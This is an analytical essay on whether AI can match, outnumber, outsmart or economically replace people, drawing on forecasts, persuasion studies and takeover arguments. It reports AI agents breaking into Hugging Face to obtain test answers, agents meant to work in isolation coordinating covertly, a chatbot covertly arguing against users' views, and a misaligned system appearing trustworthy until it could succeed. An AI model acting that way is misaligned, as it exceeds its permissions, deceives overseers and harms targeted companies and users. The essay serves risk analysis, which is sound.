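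Employees also know things about their workplace and clients that nobody has written down, including which problems to raise without being asked. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from a company that sells AI training data, a client named Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. A good adviser would also have told her that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027, but the agent did not mention this.

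People pick up much of this knowledge by doing the job. To test whether models can do something similar, Epoch AI had them play a complex board game repeatedly. The results suggested that they struggle to learn from experience (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A company can give an agent notes from earlier work, but someone has to know what to include.

AI systems are hardest to test on work that is difficult to grade, and they are also harder to train for it. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and software rewards the successful ones. This works best where a program can recognise success. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much in work whose answers are harder to check.

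METR's November tests included some hard-to-score tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too, so their performance on these tasks is lagging, with no sign yet of a fixed limit.

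### What the results imply under each reading

AI is clearly "human-competitive" if the term means producing results as good as work that experts have accepted from people. Clients would accept Fable 5.2's work on about 99 of the 240 freelance projects if its acceptance rate holds across the full set, and AI has helped settle famous open problems in mathematics. Koza's criteria required only one such result, regardless of how many other attempts failed.

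AI systems' test scores depend heavily on who chose the questions. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary computer programs. The best model scored 12% on Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026), which uses demanding problems from fields such as chip design, finance and law. Neither score measures the percentage of human work that AI can do. METR made the most direct comparison with people, and found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

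FLI's claim about breadth is much easier to defend now than it was in 2023, at least for work on a computer, because the same agent can produce work that clients approve in several unrelated trades. The agent still falls well short of FLI's standard for AGI, "humanity's best at almost any task", because it fails on most freelance projects and cannot yet meet the standard one research group sets for its own staff.

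A draft that meets 65% of a rubric is useful to a buyer only if an employee can find and fix its errors in less time than it would take to start again. The system's speed also matters. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra would need about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld, compared with 75 for an earlier model that scored lower.

Buyers can also give AI one task at a time. Epoch found no model that could do its employees' work, but it already uses AI for part of its chart-making. The designers and researchers kept their jobs, though their work changed slightly.

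## Whether AI workers could outnumber people

Raising and educating each human worker takes about twenty years. An AI company trains a model once, typically over a few months, and can then run as many instances as it has chips for. Each additional instance needs only inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. Once a model can do a task, the supply of labour for that task can therefore grow as fast as companies add chips and make the model cheaper to run.

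Epoch AI measures this labour in digital workers. One digital worker is the AI output that equals one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. Because the measure covers only those tasks, a million digital workers could not fill a million jobs. No model that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met its standard for even one employee.

### Seven million digital workers at OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could run on the hardware it already had. The method is a single division:

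digital workers = tokens the company can generate in a day ÷ tokens in one person's working day

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average about three-quarters of an English word.

Epoch estimated the first number in two ways. The first started with OpenAI's hardware, which Epoch estimated was equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. OpenAI appeared to use about 480,000 of these to run models and the rest for training and experiments. Those 480,000 could perform about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. Generating a token takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers in its file) that is active at the time. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so OpenAI could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

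The other method started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens a day at 4,000 tokens each. Epoch added a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, for a total of 20 trillion. Its estimate combining both methods was 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed a little over 30 trillion tokens a day that summer, so the figure is at least plausible.

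The number of tokens a person uses in a day is much harder to estimate. Epoch first assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers. But this treats a token of human thought as equal to one GPT-5 token. Epoch therefore also looked at METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

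Epoch combined the two approaches and estimated a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Better information about OpenAI's hardware would only partly narrow that range, because the amount of work in a token varies widely between tasks. For example, GPT-5 can translate a page with far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest, but it may use a million tokens to fix one bug.

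Some earlier estimates divided a company's computing power by that of the human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, so OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would equal about 100,000 brains. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. Part of the gap arises because this calculation assumes the brain works 24 hours a day. With an eight-hour day, the result rises to about 350,000.

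Most of the remaining gap comes from the assumption that a machine needs as much computation as a brain. At the speed of human thought, GPT-5 would use about 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than the 10^15 assumed for the brain. The brain figure is therefore much too high for work that GPT-5 can already do. Nobody knows how much computation the rest of human work would take.

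### The chips shipped through 2027

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, extended the question from one company to the whole industry. They began with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, because its supply limits how many processors manufacturers can make. They used projected shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate the number of processors equivalent to Nvidia's GB300, then multiplied it by the number of agents each could run at once. They counted each continuously running session of a leading model as one agent.

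The result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once, a range Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* also gives. Agents can work 168 hours a week, so they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could instead run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model much cheaper to run. Those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

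The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, and more than 3.5 billion people work worldwide. The leading models' agents could therefore easily work more hours than American knowledge workers, but at most about a fifth as many as all the world's workers. DeepSeek's agents could work more than twice as many hours as all the world's workers.

However, Li and Bye counted hours, while the 2025 estimate counted output. An agent that spends an hour on an unusable report adds as much to their total as one that does a week's work in that hour. Their figures also assume that every chip runs agents. If companies used only 44% of their chips to run models, as Epoch estimated for OpenAI in 2025, the range would fall to about 60 to 310 million full-time workers.

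Long assignments could further reduce the number of AI workers, because an agent has to keep a record of its earlier work in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, a 40-fold range that depends on how much text each request involves.

Demand could also limit the number of AI workers. Li and Bye calculated that if just 20% of the hardware served paying customers at October 2026 prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' annual revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold each year. So either prices will fall a long way or companies will run far fewer agents than the chips allow.

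The numbers look more dramatic in a small occupation. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) applied Epoch's method to AI research. They assumed that OpenAI could generate 10 trillion tokens a day and that a researcher's day of work was equivalent to 500,000 tokens, the average that models had produced in attempts of up to eight hours at AI research tasks. This gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way.

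The leading AI companies had only about 10,000 employees in total when Epoch made its 2025 estimate, and many of them were not researchers. Even 2 million AI workers would be an enormous addition. But Chan and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems are as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems. Their calculation also assumes that OpenAI reserves no computing power for its customers.

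### How fast the number could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI labour will keep growing far faster than human labour even after AI matches people at research. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a model that scored better on one broad test cost about $0.04. MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. If companies used both gains only to run more instances, not smarter ones, the number of instances would grow about 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5).

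At that rate, the number of instances doubles about every two and a half months. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, so it takes about 18 years to double.

More recent measurements suggest that both trends are, if anything, faster. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

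However, multiplying a fall in price by a rise in computing power counts some progress twice, because better chips both make each token cheaper and add to total computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year, and removing that gain reduces their figure of 25 to about 19. Companies can also lower prices by accepting smaller profits, without adding any instances. Li measured growth more directly in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by combining chip sales with data on how well the chips run agents.

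It would take a 500-fold increase to get from OpenAI's 7 million digital workers to 3.5 billion, about the size of the human workforce. The time needed depends heavily on the growth rate:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to grow 500-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Instances at fixed ability (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 25-fold | 1.9 years |
| Capacity to run agents (Li) | 4.6-fold | 4.1 years |
| Total AI computing capacity (Emberson) | 3.3-fold | 5.2 years |
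| Human researchers | 4% | 158 years |

Even the slowest AI trend, if it continued, would reach the target of 3.5 billion digital workers in a little over five years. But those workers could do only what GPT-5 could do in 2025, so they would run out of suitable work long before they replaced the human workforce.

In practice, companies use much of the gain for better models, so the number of instances will probably grow much more slowly than 25-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that companies do this. They think 25-fold is therefore an underestimate of the growth in AI research effort, because a few smarter models can often achieve more than many weaker ones, and they may well be right.

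Smarter models could even be fewer in number. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that much recent progress comes from letting models think for longer before they answer, which leaves less computing power for other copies. If the first AGI needs 800 million tokens for a day's work instead of 8 million, the hardware that supports 2.4 million digital workers at OpenAI would support only 24,000. This is a good reason to doubt that millions of human-level workers will appear on the day someone builds the first one, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will appear soon after. If the price of a given ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, a hundredfold extra cost disappears in less than two years.

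### Shared mistakes and work that cannot be split

A million extra workers are not always worth a million times as much as one, and this is especially true of copies. A thousand people who check a plan have had different educations and careers. A thousand instances of one model have had identical training, so they tend to miss the same things. Statistics offers a simple way to see how much this matters when someone averages many judgements. If n judges are equally accurate and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, then

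number of independent judges they are worth = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent judges and a million copies are worth only 5. A company can lower the correlation by giving the copies different information or by mixing models from different developers. Much work also doesn't involve pooling judgements. A million instances that each answer a different customer do a million times as much work as one. But if the model gets the refund policy wrong, it may mislead every customer at once, with no better-informed colleague to notice.

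Some work also has to happen in order. If steps that must follow one another take up a tenth of a project, and the rest splits perfectly, a thousand workers finish 9.9 times faster than one worker, and a million finish no more than 10 times faster. AI research has steps like this, since a large training run can take three months or more. Adding AI researchers may slow other steps down, because the researchers and their experiments compete for the same chips.

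In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that dividing, coordinating and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers could limit progress even after AI has automated research. How severe this limit would be is an open question. Chan and colleagues use an economic model in which the pace of research at any moment is proportional to

E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour and λ measures how well extra labour adds up. If researchers keep duplicating one another's work, λ is below 1. At a λ of 0.5, for instance, a thousand times as much labour makes research about 32 times faster. Historical data from three areas of AI research give an average λ of 1.4, which would make it about 16,000 times faster.

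A 16,000-fold speed-up is hard to believe, and Chan and colleagues give two reasons for caution. AI companies' computing power was growing along with their research staff, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power. Economists have also tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether the models still work when the labour force grows a thousandfold.

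A company can use extra computing power to make each AI instance think faster instead of running more instances. Faster thinking can speed up steps that must be done one after another, which more instances cannot do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Even at that speed, AI workers would have to wait for chemical reactions and clinical trials to finish.

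Some problems are also too hard for any number of mediocre workers. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against "the world". Four strong players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to show that greater ability can be worth more than a huge advantage in numbers. Chan and colleagues similarly doubt that a crowd of mediocre researchers, however large, could always replace one genius. The word "outnumber" therefore adds little to FLI's warning unless the AI systems are already good at the work. It also follows that people could be in serious trouble while they still outnumber the AI systems.

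### Models, sessions or output

The Future of Life Institute wrote of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber" people, but it is unclear what to count. Companies release only a modest number of leading models each year, so AI will not outnumber people in the foreseeable future if one counts models.

Counting sessions gives much larger numbers, but the totals depend on arbitrary choices. The hardware in Li and Bye's estimate can run at least 11 times as many agents if its owners switch from leading models to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the AI population could grow while its average ability fell. Sessions can also be very short. If 100 million are running at any moment and each lasts five minutes, about 29 billion take place in a day, more than three times the number of people alive. Chips that hold one copy of a model usually work on many sessions at once, so there are far fewer loaded copies than sessions.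 It isn't obvious whether a mind, if there is one, would belong to the model, the loaded copy or the session. Anyone with spare chips could add to the count, which would be a serious problem if each session had a vote.

A count of sessions also leaves out whether they act together. Two instances of the same model might negotiate for a buyer and a seller, with different instructions and private information, and behave as two parties with opposed interests. A million instances with the same instructions and habits might behave more like one actor working on many tasks at once. If one person in a group that large wanted to betray an employer, most colleagues would probably not go along, but if one instance were disposed to do so, the others probably would be too.

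Instances meant to work separately can still coordinate. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents security tests that each was supposed to do in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, according to Chan and colleagues. For anyone worried about losing control, whether agents can coordinate matters as well as how many there are.

Output is the most useful measure for questions about jobs, and Epoch tried to estimate it in terms of digital workers. Such an estimate has to specify which tasks it covers. Machines could do more arithmetic than the entire human population decades ago, but most workers kept their jobs because arithmetic was only a small part of what employers needed from them.

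## What it would take for AI to outsmart people

To outsmart people, an AI system would have to get its way when its aims conflict with theirs. Being better at puzzles is not enough because an opponent, unlike a puzzle, can notice what is happening and change plans, call for help or cut the power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI system that sought power would work against the people containing it.

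Winning also depends on what each side starts with. The best chess engine would lose to a decent amateur if it began the game with only its king and pawns. People start with most of the advantages, since they own the data centres, run the police and courts, and can act in the physical world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction between capability and power. The worry is that an AI system could gain those advantages over time. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, names planning, persuasion and coordination as the abilities that would let it do so.

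### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms that an intelligence far beyond ours could take. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind can do, but much faster. He imagined a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

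A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any one of them. Companies already work this way on a small scale, since no single engineer could design and build an airliner. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person but thinks much better. No number of chimpanzees would discover calculus, and there might likewise be discoveries that such a system could make but no number of people could.

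Speed, numbers and better thinking would each help AI in a different way in a conflict with people. A faster opponent can act before the other side has met to discuss the problem, and a more numerous one can try many plans at once. Better thinking is the hardest to prepare for, because the weaker side may not see why a move is dangerous until it has lost.

### Where AI already beats the experts

AI surpassed the experts on several famous mathematical problems in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In total, the agents worked up to 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years of full-time work. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can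 "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

That seems to reflect the agents' speed and numbers, and it is unclear how much of the central idea was their own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup without any outside force, made with a great deal of help from AI, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

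Better evidence of quality comes from OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI came up with a completely new construction for the proof. OpenAI also proved that randomness doesn't let computers with very little memory solve more problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, again with AI, followed in November.

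Mathematics, however, suits AI unusually well. A program can check a proof, so thousands of agents can fail repeatedly as long as one succeeds, and nobody is trying to stop them. A system in a conflict with people would get fewer attempts, and each failure would put them on guard.

### Winning arguments

Persuasion is closer to a contest, because the other person can resist. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with unusually persuasive people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again.

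AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the proposals and prepared for about eight hours. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, and ordinary online workers by 4.7. The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI but still trailed it by 4.1 points.

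The AI's advantage seems to have come from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

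The AI was also better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

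People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, and getting that agreement is a large part of persuading someone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without it. The study gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some users, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, at a tenth of the size of the open conversation's effect.

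The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the topic. But this rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because users whose conversations offered more chances were no more persuaded than the rest. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

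Velez and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a chatbot could quietly sway a whole electorate, at least through a change to its instructions alone. Their result is less reassuring about people who consult AI all day on the decision it might influence. A manager who asks an AI system whether its successor is safe to release has already raised the topic and has a strong reason to read a long answer.

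### The argument for sudden displacement

The argument that AI could displace people suddenly has four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research, including the work of designing its successors.
2. The resulting systems far exceed people.
3. Their aims differ from people's aims.
4. People cannot correct them.

If all four are true, people could lose control within months or a few years. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming faster research. It argues that companies have strong incentives to build powerful agents, that imperfectly controlled agents are easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and that some of those agents will seek power. Faster research would mainly give people less time to notice and fix problems.

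The best-known detailed scenario of how AI could outsmart people is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models mainly to do AI research. By early 2026, the models make the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, and in January 2027 a model called Agent-2 triples the pace. China steals Agent-2 a month later, and the AI race intensifies. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at every task.

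In the scenario, OpenBrain has written down the goals and rules it wants its models to follow, but it cannot check whether training has instilled them. In September 2027, it has a superhuman AI researcher, Agent-4, whose goals differ from those the company intended. Staff come to suspect this, and in October the scenario splits into two endings. In one, the company races on to superintelligence, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can oversee them.

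Kokotajlo and his co-authors called the pace of 2027 roughly their median guess, and thought progress could plausibly be five times slower or faster. Their dates for 2026 can now be compared with events:

| Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2026: AI automates much of coding | AI's share of approved code at Anthropic passed 80% by May |
| Mid-2026: China merges its AI research under state direction | The AI Futures Project saw no sign of this by August |
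| Mid-2026: Chinese models trail by about six months | They trailed by about four months on one index |
| Mid-2026: the leading company is secure against criminal hackers and insiders | The AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against AI agents |

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. If that pace held, the events the scenario places in December 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

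The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. On 10 November, the project titled its latest update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

The simplest method in the August update is easy to check. It starts from u, the factor by which AI speeds up coding today, and assumes that u − 1 doubles every d months until the speed-up reaches U, the level of an automated coder:

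months remaining = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. But this date depends heavily on today's speed-up. Anthropic's staff put it at 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found at most 1.2, which would delay it to May 2029, though METR thought its figures were too low. A 20-month spread from one input makes the November title look more confident than the method justifies.

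### Whether faster research feeds on itself

AI already speeds up AI research. Chan and colleagues report that, with only high-level supervision, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August. Whether this process could sustain itself is disputed, because easy discoveries run out and each further advance takes more effort than the last.

Economists describe this balance with r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1, because each round of progress then supplies more than enough automated labour to produce the next. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a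 year and a half.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single number hides the need for two kinds of improvement. AI must become able to do more kinds of research task and must also do more work with the same computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the available computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Whether progress takes off therefore depends on the smaller of the returns to efficiency and capability.

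Tadepalli estimates that the return on research effort is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, and the 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling research effort multiplies the supply of automated labour by 2.1, which is barely enough for progress to keep accelerating. Progress slows if the return is 0.45, because the same doubling multiplies the supply by less than 1.4. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

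Even that figure comes from a model that omits a possible obstacle, the computing power needed for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that acceleration through software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they must. A self-sustaining explosion is therefore a real possibility but far from certain.

### How far beyond people

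Faster research might still produce systems that are much better at some tasks than others. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical problems with checkable answers, but not on millions of coups or corporate takeovers. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give people more time to respond.

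Superior ability also doesn't always produce a proportionate advantage. The AI in the persuasion experiments beat world-champion debaters, yet slightly more than half of the people who initially opposed a proposal still did not support it afterwards. But a system may not need to be better at everything. People control much of what they own through computers, so a large lead in computer security could matter far more than a large lead in geometry.

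### Whether AI would want power

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the idea that intelligent machines would try to take over. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate. In their view, people have that drive because they evolved as social animals that competed for status. Machines did not evolve that way, so they would have the drive only if someone built it in.

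Stuart Russell replies that a machine could seek power without any such drive. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that a capable machine with a fixed objective would gather resources and resist interference, because both help it reach almost any objective. His usual example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

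LeCun is right about the origin of the human drive, but that doesn't answer Russell's argument. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved somewhat as Russell predicts. They gained access nobody had given them, and their only aim was to get the answers to a test.

Stealing answers is still far from seeking control of the world. Carlsmith points out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that a takeover attempt makes sense for an AI system only if it has a realistic chance of success and prefers the likely result to what it could get by cooperating. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much about an agent whose goals are unknown, unless that agent is within reach of near-total power.

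AI systems could also gain some kinds of power without taking any from people. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* treats money as a form of power, and a growing economy can make both sides richer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that military power is different because one side's gain is usually the other's loss. It adds that people would use their power to disable a system with the wrong aims, which gives that system a reason to disempower them first.

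Experimental evidence that people could lose control of AI is suggestive but limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of traits such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points that way but has serious weaknesses. Most of the evidence came from artificial tests, and none of it covered systems newer than mid-2025. Uuk and two co-authors are affiliated with FLI, but the team was fairly strict with evidence that would have helped FLI's case. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to dismiss as artificial because the agents attacked a real company.

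### Whether people could correct it

The obvious objection to the last premise is that people can retrain a misbehaving system or switch it off. Anthony Aguirre of FLI argues in *Control Inversion* that neither would work against superintelligence. He defines control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down.

Aguirre illustrates the difficulty of controlling superintelligence with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive works for a week, the staff work for nearly a year. Instructions arrive long after the situations they address have passed, and the executive has to rely on summaries written by the staff. Aguirre concludes that superintelligence would absorb power from its owners instead of granting it to them. The race would only determine which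 company or country introduced an uncontrollable system into the world.

This is a strong argument against racing to build systems with unknown aims, but it is weaker when the aims are right. Aguirre contends that control would be impossible or meaningless even then, but an owner who cannot override a system may still get what they want from it, as a patient does from a good surgeon.

A company could also control a system that works faster than people by requiring human approval before any important step, but the system would lose much of the speed that made it valuable. A rival without that rule would then pull ahead, so Aguirre's argument depends partly on competition between companies. He accepts that people might keep control of superintelligence if developers used formally verified systems and expanded the systems' abilities gradually, but says this would require a near-complete reversal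 of current practice.

Other AI systems could do some of the checking at machine speed, but Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem. They also warn that people may lose the expertise to spot errors as they do less of the research themselves. Good behaviour so far is only limited evidence that people will be able to correct AI systems later. If Carlsmith is right that a takeover attempt makes sense only with a realistic chance of success, a system with bad aims would have reason to behave like a trustworthy one while it lacked that chance.

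## The economic argument for replacement, and its limits

AI systems could replace people if employers and customers found them a better value than human labor, even if AI never outwitted people in a conflict. According to the economic argument for replacement, this could become true of nearly all work, and wages would then collapse or stop mattering. Many economists think this repeats an old mistake, because people have predicted the end of work since the first textile machines and have so far been wrong.

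### Why earlier machines did not end work

Most machines take over tasks, and a job usually contains several. Suppose a workshop sells 1,000 tables a year at $100 each, and the whole price pays for labour: $60 for cutting and $40 for finishing. A machine then does the cutting for $10 a table, and competition brings the price down to $50. Each table now pays for only $40 of labour, but the lower price attracts more buyers. If sales reach 2,500, the workshop pays as much in wages as before. If sales stay at 1,000, most of the workers lose their jobs, but customers have $50,000 left over to spend on other things, which someone has to make.

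Economists use the name "lump of labour fallacy" for the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. The economist Wassily Leontief, in a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted, added another reason why wages rose. Steam engines and their successors replaced muscle, but someone had to control and guide them, so demand for mental work grew. People also took part of the gain as free time. The average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, according to Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*

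The adjustment could still go badly. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) describes the Great Depression as partly a failed adjustment. Farms became so productive that food prices and farm incomes collapsed. Farm families could then buy less from the cities, and many could not afford to move there or retrain. In this account, they got into factory work only through the spending and training of the Second World War.

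### If machines can do the new tasks too

Korinek and Stiglitz point out that every past wave of automation left large areas of work that only people could do. Displaced workers moved into those areas. If AI could do every task as well as a person, displaced workers would have no such work to move into. New kinds of jobs would not help, because AI could do them as soon as they existed.

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that new jobs would protect workers from replacement. New jobs mostly recombine small tasks that people already did. For example, the work that language models created for "prompt engineers" consisted of deciding what output was wanted, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do each of those tasks can do the new job.

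Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model to show what such machines would do to wages. Output depends on capital, such as buildings and equipment, and on labour, which is the sum of human and machine workers. For example, suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labour, so half of it goes to the owners of capital and half to labour. With 100 units of capital and 100 people, output is 100 and people earn 50. Now add machines that do the work of 300 people. Output doubles to 200, but people are only a quarter of the labour force, so they earn 25. Their wages have halved, and the owners of capital now earn 100 instead of 50.

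In the longer run, the high return gives owners a reason to invest. If capital grows to 400 units, output reaches 400 and people earn 50 again, as they did at the start, but their share of income has fallen from 50% to 12.5%. This recovery depends on being able to produce more of whatever labour works with, and people can't produce much more land. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if land runs short, real wages fall and landowners collect the gains.

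The argument depends heavily on AI being able to do every task, which it cannot yet do. As long as some essential tasks still need people, those people may be able to charge a great deal for doing them. Korinek and Suh asked how long that would last.

### A race between automation and investment

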